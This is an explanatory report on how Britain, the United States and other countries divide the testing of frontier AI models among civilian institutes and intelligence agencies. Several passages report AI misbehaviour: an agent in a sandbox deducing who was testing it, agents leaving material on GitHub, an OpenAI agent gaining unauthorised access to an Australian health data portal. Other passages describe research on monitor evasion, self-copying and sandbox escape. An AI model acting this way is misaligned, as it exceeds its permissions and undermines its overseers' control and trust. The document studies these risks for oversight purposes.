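UK AISI also funds and conducts research on preventing such behaviour. This includes alignment research, on making models behave as their developers intend, and control research, on limiting the damage if alignment partly fails. The institute's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, with total funding of £27 million from several partners. The institute's own staff have attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their internal agents, to find out what those systems miss.

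Other projects test particular steps towards loss of control. One measures whether models can copy themselves to new machines, and another whether agents can break out of a "sandbox", the sealed environment in which testers run them. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform, having tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may also learn that it is being tested, which would make other test results harder to trust.

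### The uses of publication

Because UK AISI published the details, readers can discount its results where the tests went wrong. They know that a faulty router gave the models a head start in Zero Energy, and that some of the instructions in July were wrong. Souly and colleagues print five of their scenarios' starting points, picked at random, so readers can judge whether the wording encouraged the model to attack. They also disclose that OpenAI's safety report on Astra used results from an earlier, less realistic version of their test. For the July incident, UK AISI planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An intelligence agency can ask only colleagues with the right clearance to review its work.

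Developers can use the findings to fix faults. In 2025 the British government said the institute finds weaknesses in leading systems and works with their developers to repair them before wide release. This work may explain some of the 40-fold improvement in jailbreak times, although the companies were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons. Sensitive details go first to the people who can act on them. Before publishing its incident report, UK AISI told GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project, about the incident, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind.

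Other officials can also build on the results. The NCSC used the Zero Energy test to tell British organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC's Peter Haigh combined the test with the institute's work on open-weight models and predicted that anyone would be able to download something comparable to Astra during 2027, as Help Net Security reported. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He based that judgement partly on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many organisations protect their networks, because the test alone could not have supported it.

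Publishing is risky because attackers can read the reports and future models may train on them. UK AISI reduces these risks partly by describing attacks in general terms. But when CAISI stopped publishing in 2026, other countries and the American public lost access to its new results.

### Shared measurement

Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of safety institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founder. The founders include France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which are not in the Five Eyes. The network gives these five countries a way to learn about frontier models that does not depend on being a close intelligence ally of the United States.

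The network mostly works on methods for evaluating AI. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up good practice for evaluations. A year earlier, institutes had run a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. Without shared methods, one government could call a model dangerous and another call it safe merely because the first had let it run for longer. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing use changes both the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast AI appears to be progressing.

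Institutes do much of their closer work in pairs. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share research and access to models. Later that year, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026, UK AISI made an agreement with Australia's new institute, and Britain issued a joint statement with Germany.

### What the institutes depend on

Developers decide which unreleased models an institute can test and whether it can switch off the models' filters. An institute might not know about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

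Testers also have little time, only the period between receiving a model and its release. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, but testers can run many copies at once, so an existing test may fit in that period. A new test probably won't if it takes five months to build. This matters most for behaviour that no earlier model has shown. UK AISI was able to design its supply-chain test because agents had already done such things in the real world, and it calls finding new kinds of failure in advance an urgent and open problem.

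Running a test is fairly cheap. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 at the median price. But a shortage of computing power still affects the results. UK AISI stopped each Mythos Preview attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), when performance was still improving. A well-funded state could run the model for longer, so the published score is closer to a minimum than a maximum. Alignment research needs even more computing power, because it often involves training models as well as questioning them.

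More money would ease some of these problems, but an institute would still not know who means to do harm. UK AISI cannot find out whether a particular group has chosen a target or has already obtained a dangerous model. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute on what an attacker with such a model would still have to do, including breaking in and staying ahead of any security team. The intelligence agencies have to judge whether anyone is close to managing that.

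## How did US intelligence agencies gain a leading part in testing AI models?

In October 2024 the NSA's one specialised job in testing AI models was to find out, by secret methods, whether they could help with hacking. A civilian institute dealt with the developers and led most of the other tests. By the summer of 2026 the NSA's director had the power to decide how good at hacking a model must be before the government gives it special treatment, and President Trump had cancelled the document that gave the institute its role. He made these changes in an executive order on 2 June and a memorandum on 5 June.

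### Biden's division of the work

President Biden set out the earlier arrangement in an October 2024 memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25. It made the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the government's main point of contact for AI developers. The institute would arrange voluntary tests of new models before and after release. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would warn the developer.

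The institute also led the unclassified tests, which covered cyber, biological and chemical risks, and what models could do without human direction. Biden asked it to check, for example, whether a model could carry out malicious actions by itself or automate the development of other dangerous models. A civilian body therefore helped assess loss of control as well as hostile use.

Biden assigned classified testing to the agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA had 120 days to develop, through its AI Security Center, fast and systematic classified tests of whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department had the same deadline for tests of nuclear and radiological risks, which Biden excluded from the institute's remit. For chemical and biological threats, he asked only for a roadmap to classified testing.

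Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute, so it could see more test results than any single agency. The TRAINS taskforce, which the institute began to chair a month later, served the same purpose. But companies could refuse to take part, and because Congress had passed no law creating the institute, a later president could end the arrangement by executive action.

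### CAISI in the spring of 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden executive order on which NSM-25 was based, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He left the memorandum in force for another 16 months, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept its main idea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later summarised the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations. The plan also recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies with expertise in cyber-attacks and weapons.

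CAISI tested models through agreements with individual developers. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. After three more companies signed in May 2026, CAISI was formally in its strongest position yet, able to test the models of five leading developers.

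CAISI's position inside the government was much weaker. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, CAISI got a new director in April and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body, has been acting director since.

In October, CNA carried a report from The Information, a news website, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also invited two White House officials to manage CAISI jointly. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy. The Information cited a senior Commerce Department official and dated the invitation to six months earlier. If the report is right, the White House had a role in running CAISI before Trump signed either of the June documents.

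That spring, Anthropic's Mythos models made hacking by AI an urgent concern for the administration. Such models had thrown the administration's hands-off AI strategy into disarray, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been pushing for security to play a bigger role in evaluating models, and the Journal called the June order a win for them. The intelligence agencies wanted a bigger role too, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

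While officials were finishing the order, the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements, the Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers the testing of new models. Trump put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of Defense (which his administration calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models.

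The benchmark is a secret process for assessing how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The NSA's director uses it to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department, but does not need their agreement. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public.

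Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. In return, the government must protect the developer's confidential information and guard against leaks by its staff.

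The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a few banks on 1 May and to everyone else on 1 June. Government testers could have it from 1 April, and the banks would then have a month to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals could use the model. Since 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer the testers only a week and still be within the framework.

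Section 3 is therefore partly a plan to equip cyber defenders. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate fixes. These tasks help explain why the Treasury, which has no history of testing AI models, is listed first among the departments in charge.

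The order gives the Commerce Department, which led most of this work under NSM-25, only an advisory role. The three departments must consult it, through the director of NIST, on the benchmark and the framework. But the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about the threshold, and the order does not mention CAISI, so the government's most experienced testers of commercial models have no guaranteed say in which models meet the threshold.

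The threshold concerns cyber capability alone. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall below it, and the framework would give its developer no reason to show it to anyone early. CAISI might still test the model if the developer had signed one of CAISI's own agreements. Cyber skill is more relevant to loss of control, because an agent that escapes from its developer's computers will often have to exploit software flaws to do it. But a test of hacking ability measures only whether a model can break into a system when told to, and the worry about loss of control is that it might do so against instructions.

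Trump also ruled out a licensing system. Section 3 does not authorise any requirement that developers obtain a licence, permit or government clearance before releasing a model. A developer breaks no rule if it never asks whether its model is covered, and it can release a model even after a worrying assessment. That limit applies only to section 3. The administration has used other means to restrict a model, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to one in June.

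The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary system could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for attackers. The order provides no new money, and the service found it unclear which bodies would do the technical work.

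Because the benchmark is secret, developers cannot run it themselves to see whether a model is close to the threshold, though secrecy also makes it harder for them to tailor a model to the test. If the threshold stays fixed while models improve, more models will cross it every year, until it no longer singles out the most dangerous ones. The NSA's director would then have to raise it, and outsiders might not learn of the change.

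### What NSPM-11 added and removed

Three days after the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That ended the institute's formal position as the main point of contact for developers. The White House addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, not including the Secretary of Commerce.

In Section 5(f), Trump gave the NSA's director (acting for the Secretary of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI for national security. Kratsios and Cairncross review the methods before any publication, and parts may stay classified.

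These methods have a different purpose from the benchmark in the executive order, which measures what a commercial model could do in an attacker's hands. The memorandum is mainly about AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. A test of such AI might check whether a program that sorts satellite images still works after an enemy has tampered with some of the images. Even so, the NSA now has a leading part in writing both kinds of test, and Kratsios and Cairncross have a say in both.

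Trump also asked for a plan to give national security agencies enough computing power, including an AI test range if Congress provides the money. He told the agencies to prioritize research on "controllability", which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Losing that ability is close to what people fear when they talk about loss of control, but the research is meant to serve the agencies' own missions. It doesn't require anyone to check whether a company's unreleased model would stay under control.

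When NSM-25 lapsed, the Energy Department also lost its explicit assignment to lead the testing of AI models for nuclear risks. It still has the weapons laboratories and its legal powers over nuclear secrets, so it will probably continue this work. The public text of the June documents doesn't assign it this work, but NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which was due in early September and may assign additional tasks.

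### The halt in publication

About a week after signing the order, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, the Wall Street Journal reported. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Cairncross and other officials had ordered the halt while the government implemented the executive order. They said CAISI was still evaluating models and working with other agencies, but that losing its public work had put its future at risk.

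All of this comes from unnamed sources, some of whom seem to have taken a side in the dispute. The Hindustan Times version describes officials upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On the record, a White House spokeswoman said that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In the quoted statement, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

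In July, a month after the reported instruction, CAISI still released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, a preliminary one of Kimi K3. Either the halt had exceptions, perhaps for foreign models, or officials approved these two reports. NIST also launched a new evaluation programme that month. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data.

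By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI's public reports had stopped. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research, this time without attributing the claim to unnamed officials. There is now good evidence that publication stopped, but only anonymous sources have said who ordered the halt.

In late October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI. Its 600 chemistry questions could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and that the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use. The benchmark is useful to other testers, but it does not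 replace CAISI's assessments of particular models.

### The August framework

The agencies finalised the voluntary framework in August and left open-weight models out of it. Review before release matters most for these models, because their developers cannot recall them afterwards.

The exclusion does more harm when an American company is about to publish a powerful open-weight model than when a Chinese one is. The American company might have agreed to an early test, while Chinese companies were unlikely to submit unreleased models anyway. If UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag is right, a model that the NSA examined in secret in the spring could have a freely downloadable equal by the end of the year.

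DiMolfetta reported that a top official wanted the NSA to have access to "all the models", not only the covered ones. This is partly because nobody can be sure that a model falls below the threshold without testing it. A developer's own estimate may be too low, particularly if its engineers have spent less time than a determined attacker would on drawing out the model's full capabilities. Under the framework, however, the NSA can request access but cannot require it.

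CAISI still has some part in this testing. In October, CNA described it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but gave no details.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, gained a leading part in AI policy on 4 October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI and named Clayton to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This role does not come from Executive Order 14409, which gives the Director no task.

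Clayton had run the intelligence agencies only since August. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes his career as a federal prosecutor in New York and, in Trump's first term, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. His appointment is therefore only partly a victory for the intelligence agencies, because he thinks about AI at least partly as a financial regulator would.

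The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The article does not list the head of CAISI or the director of the NSA among the participants.

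The White House had released few details of the Force. According to press reports on its charter, the Force will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. This is much broader than the cyber threshold in the executive order. The charter also reportedly proposes that the Force consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards.

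The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, or later if they began when Trump formally established the Force. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

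As described so far, the Force coordinates and advises but does not test models. Its recommendations on standards and reporting could still change who tests them, because they will come from a group that Clayton chairs and that has no obvious seat for the government's civilian testers.

### Changes since October

About a week after Trump announced the Force, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the website that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move, according to CNA. In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All three sources were anonymous, but they all described CAISI moving closer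 to the White House.

The White House has gained at least as much from the reorganisation as the NSA. Cairncross and Kratsios must be consulted about the NSA's threshold, they review its testing methods, and they seem to supervise CAISI. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

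The administration has meanwhile left AI companies to do much of the checking for loss of control. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models in training and in use, and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. They also agreed to outside checks.

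The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor any of this. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire their own external auditors by the end of the month. They aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA does not mention a role for CAISI or the NSA.

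Two bills in Congress would settle by law how the work is divided, in different ways. The House science committee approved one of them, Jay Obernolte's, on 25 June, three weeks after the executive order. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would establish CAISI in law, so that a president could no longer abolish it by memorandum.

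The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the NSA's reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

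A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would close the gap for a model that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. It would also make the NSA, an intelligence agency, much more like a regulator. In mid-November the bill was still before two House committees.

### Who tests what, before and after

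The last column is based on public documents and press reports up to early December 2026. The classified annex to NSPM-11 could change several of its entries.

| Task | Under NSM-25, from October 2024 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | The civilian institute | No single office; the executive order refers to "the Federal Government" |
| Unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks | The civilian institute | CAISI, under its agreements with developers |
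| Classified cyber tests | The NSA | The NSA with the Treasury and CISA; the NSA's director sets the threshold |
| Nuclear tests | The Energy Department | No public assignment; the Energy Department keeps its expertise and legal powers |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | A roadmap from the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute | No public assignment |
| Dangerous behaviour without human direction | The civilian institute | Companies and the auditors they hire, under a voluntary accord |
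| Test methods for national security AI | Several agencies, each for its own systems | The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Publication of results | The civilian institute | Stopped, apart from two reports on Chinese models in July |
| Advice to the president on AI risks | Regular reports from the institute | A report from the Super Intelligence Force, due in early 2027 |

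## How do Britain and other countries divide the work?

Britain has kept AI model testing in a civilian institute, while the United States has handed part of it to the NSA. But in 2026 the British government moved its institute to the centre of government, and MI5 opened a centre that combines the institute's findings with secret intelligence. France, Canada, Australia and the European Union also have civilian testers. They differ in how close those testers are to people who handle secrets and whether anyone can make a company cooperate.

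### Who does what in Britain

UK AISI spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 Burnham broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which aims to use AI to transform public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, is a former government chief scientific adviser and reports directly to the prime minister. The analysts who support the Joint Intelligence Committee are also in the Cabinet Office, which could make it easier for the institute to work with them, but the government presented the move mainly as a way to speed up AI adoption.

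Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its staff can see secret reporting on who is attacking British networks. In early 2025, the NCSC and the technology department produced a code of practice for securing AI systems. The NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* describes the code as the basis for a new global standard. The code aims to protect AI systems from attackers, whereas UK AISI mostly studies the damage AI systems could do.

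The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings the intelligence agencies together with universities to work on AI and cyber security. The government launched it in November 2024 with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl, the defence ministry's research arm), the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The company Plexal, also a partner, lists UK AISI as another. Oxford's researchers study topics such as risks in AI supply chains and how ready countries are to secure AI, according to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*. The government hoped its money would attract more from industry, and planned to work with the Five Eyes countries and NATO allies first, according to Security World Market's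 *UK aims to stay one step ahead with new AI security research*.

None of these bodies can order an AI company to hand over a model.

### What passes between them

The movement of staff is the easiest part to document. In 2023 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute, according to BusinessCloud, and the institute kept the board when it opened. In 2025 GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director. Transformer, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected this to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology investor and former government adviser, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The institute also says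 that some of its policy and strategy staff came from the national security community. People who have worked for both an intelligence agency and the institute know which questions each can answer, even when they cannot repeat what they read there.

Official documents contain much less about secret information. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said industry cannot replicate "sovereign classified intelligence", and then praised UK AISI's testing of Mythos. Kyle told the Commons committee in 2025 that the institute worked closely with Dstl on "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning those with both peaceful and military uses, and built on the NCSC's expertise. Neither text covers how many of the institute's staff may read intelligence, or whether an agency can put a secret question into one of the institute's tests. So there is good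 evidence that the institute and the agencies cooperate, but little about what the agencies share.

Test results are shared more visibly, and both developers and the NCSC have acted on them. In a written answer of 27 March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute also shares its insights with government departments to help them manage risks to critical infrastructure. He was replying to an MP or peer who had asked how the institute receives systematic reports of incidents involving autonomous AI in that infrastructure. He described the institute's collaboration with developers but did not name any reporting system.

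That October he announced that the institute, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the government also planned to amend a cyber security bill to cover serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". She thought any duty to report might fall only on the victims, such as operators of essential services; if she is right, the institute would learn about an escaped agent from the organisations it had broken into.

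### What the 2025 change of name altered

In a February 2025 statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the institute's staff had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. But Kyle's letter to the committee shows that the remit changed slightly. His department would deal with bias and discrimination through other programmes. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which includes Chinese models and those with published weights.

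The institute has kept some of its work on society. Its published list of research areas still includes how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads through critical sectors. The list also includes AI alignment, control and autonomy, the areas most relevant to loss of control. It therefore suggests a smaller change than the new name does.

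Critics were more worried about whom the institute would work with. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that these systems have cyber vulnerabilities. The official texts describe the partnership as an assessment of risks, but they don't rule out helping the armed forces adopt AI. An institute that did both might find it awkward to publish a damning report on a system that the defence ministry had just bought.

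### MI5's new centre and the briefing of ministers

On 13 October 2026 McCallum announced that MI5 had opened an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) at its headquarters. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) says the centre produces "all-source" assessments, which combine secret and public information, and is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities". UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which summarises a Politico report, says the centre will draw on the expertise of UK AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. McCallum wanted to prevent these bodies from giving ministers conflicting assessments. The government, not the centre, will decide how to respond to a threat.

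MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and for threats from foreign states. The older one, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, has brought together staff from different agencies since 2003. Before that, a minister might have received separate papers on the same plot from MI5, the police and GCHQ, each based on part of the evidence.

AI creates the same problem. UK AISI might find that a new model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, while MI5 has a suspect who seems to be stuck on that step. Neither fact is very alarming alone, but an analyst who sees both would probably want to call the police and the model's developer that day.

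The example fits McCallum's priorities. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he attached the "greatest weight" to bioweapons among kinds of misuse, though he said the risk had not yet been realised. The centre looks less well suited to assessing loss of control. McCallum said the possibility of AI that can out-think people deserved serious attention, "including in MI5". But of the bodies the centre draws on, only UK AISI studies that possibility in depth, so an all-source assessment of it may consist largely of the institute's findings.

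Ministers hear about AI by several other routes. The institute can contact the most senior ministers directly, as it did when it wrote to Burnham about losing control of AI. In 2025 the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* announced that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would also advise the prime minister, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary. She is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

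The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ also brief the Cabinet together about once a year. At the October 2026 briefing, McCallum told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about, according to a report in The Times summarised in Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of the coronavirus pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, when people saw warning signs and did too little. The briefing was a routine review, not a response to an imminent danger.

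Having several routes for warnings to reach ministers makes it harder for one official to suppress them. It also lets ministers choose the adviser they like best, which is one reason to want a single agreed assessment. The creation of AITAC suggests that the intelligence agencies thought this was a more pressing problem than suppressed warnings.

### Britain's dependence on American models

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. By September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House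 wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is not an intelligence agency.

An American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Bloomberg called it a change of policy. Both could be right if American testers had always gone first but had not previously asked companies to delay British access.

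The documented loss of access is smaller than some headlines suggested. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given only to American organisations, but that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October, after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He suggested that this might not last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

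The institute could do little about the interruption because neither its budget nor Britain's membership of the Five Eyes gave it a right to access the models.

### France

France placed its institute closer to the security establishment from the beginning. The government announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business.

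INESIA is a partnership of existing bodies, with no separate legal status and no power to compel developers. Its members are the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that helps regulators examine digital platforms. Its evaluations can therefore draw on people who test medical devices and people who track hackers.

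The SGDSN coordinates security policy and sets the rules for protecting state secrets, while separate services collect intelligence at home and abroad. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, whereas the NCSC is part of an agency that intercepts foreign communications. INESIA's closest route to secret information is through ANSSI and the SGDSN. This connection gives it colleagues with security clearance but does not make it part of the intelligence services.

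In 2025 French testers joined Britain, Singapore and others in the international network's joint exercise on AI agents, and the participants published their methods and findings. VIGINUM, another body under the SGDSN, publishes detailed investigations of foreign influence campaigns. In February 2024 it exposed a network of pro-Russian websites that it called Portal Kombat. A security secretariat can evidently tolerate publication, but exposing a hostile campaign helps France, while exposing a weakness in a French company's model might not.

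### Canada and Australia

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute, which also uses the abbreviation CAISI, in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute belongs to the federal industry department and has no power to compel companies. CIFAR, a research charity, runs the part of the institute's programme that funds academics, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses.

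The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, reports to the defence minister and includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which publishes threat assessments and advice. The law bars CSE from directing its foreign intelligence and cyber security work at anyone in Canada, so it could not use that work to spy on a developer in Toronto. Canada's AI safety institute can consult the cyber centre, but the institute's main strength is research that academics can publish. It is a partner in UK AISI's Alignment Project, which is a sensible choice for a small institute because alignment research needs no state secrets and other countries can use the results.

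Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and also placed it in its industry department. The institute tests models and advises ministers and regulators, who keep their own legal powers. The Australian Signals Directorate, in the defence portfolio, runs the national cyber security centre.

Australia made one of its best-known decisions about a foreign AI developer before its AI safety institute existed. In February 2025, after advice from the security agencies, the home affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices. It said the products posed an "unacceptable level of security risk" but did not publish the intelligence behind that judgement. The order concerned the security of government information rather than catastrophic risk, but it shows how quickly a government can act on secret advice and how little the public can then check. Seven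 months later, CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's models, with figures that outsiders could dispute.

In a more serious case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and officials disclosed the breach in September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The signals agency would be the natural choice to investigate a hacked government network, while the new institute would be better placed to work out why the agent did it.

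### The European Union

The EU's arrangement is the opposite of Britain's. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, including the power to demand information and impose fines, but no intelligence agency works alongside it. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

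An EU intelligence centre in Brussels writes assessments, but it relies on what national services choose to send. If the French or German service learned that a terrorist group was using a particular AI model, it would have no general duty to tell the AI Office. The office could question the developer about the model's safeguards without knowing that the group existed. In 2025 the office sought outside contractors to help it evaluate dangerous capabilities, with a budget of about €9 million. Contractors can provide technical skill, but they cannot give the office access to member states' secret intelligence.

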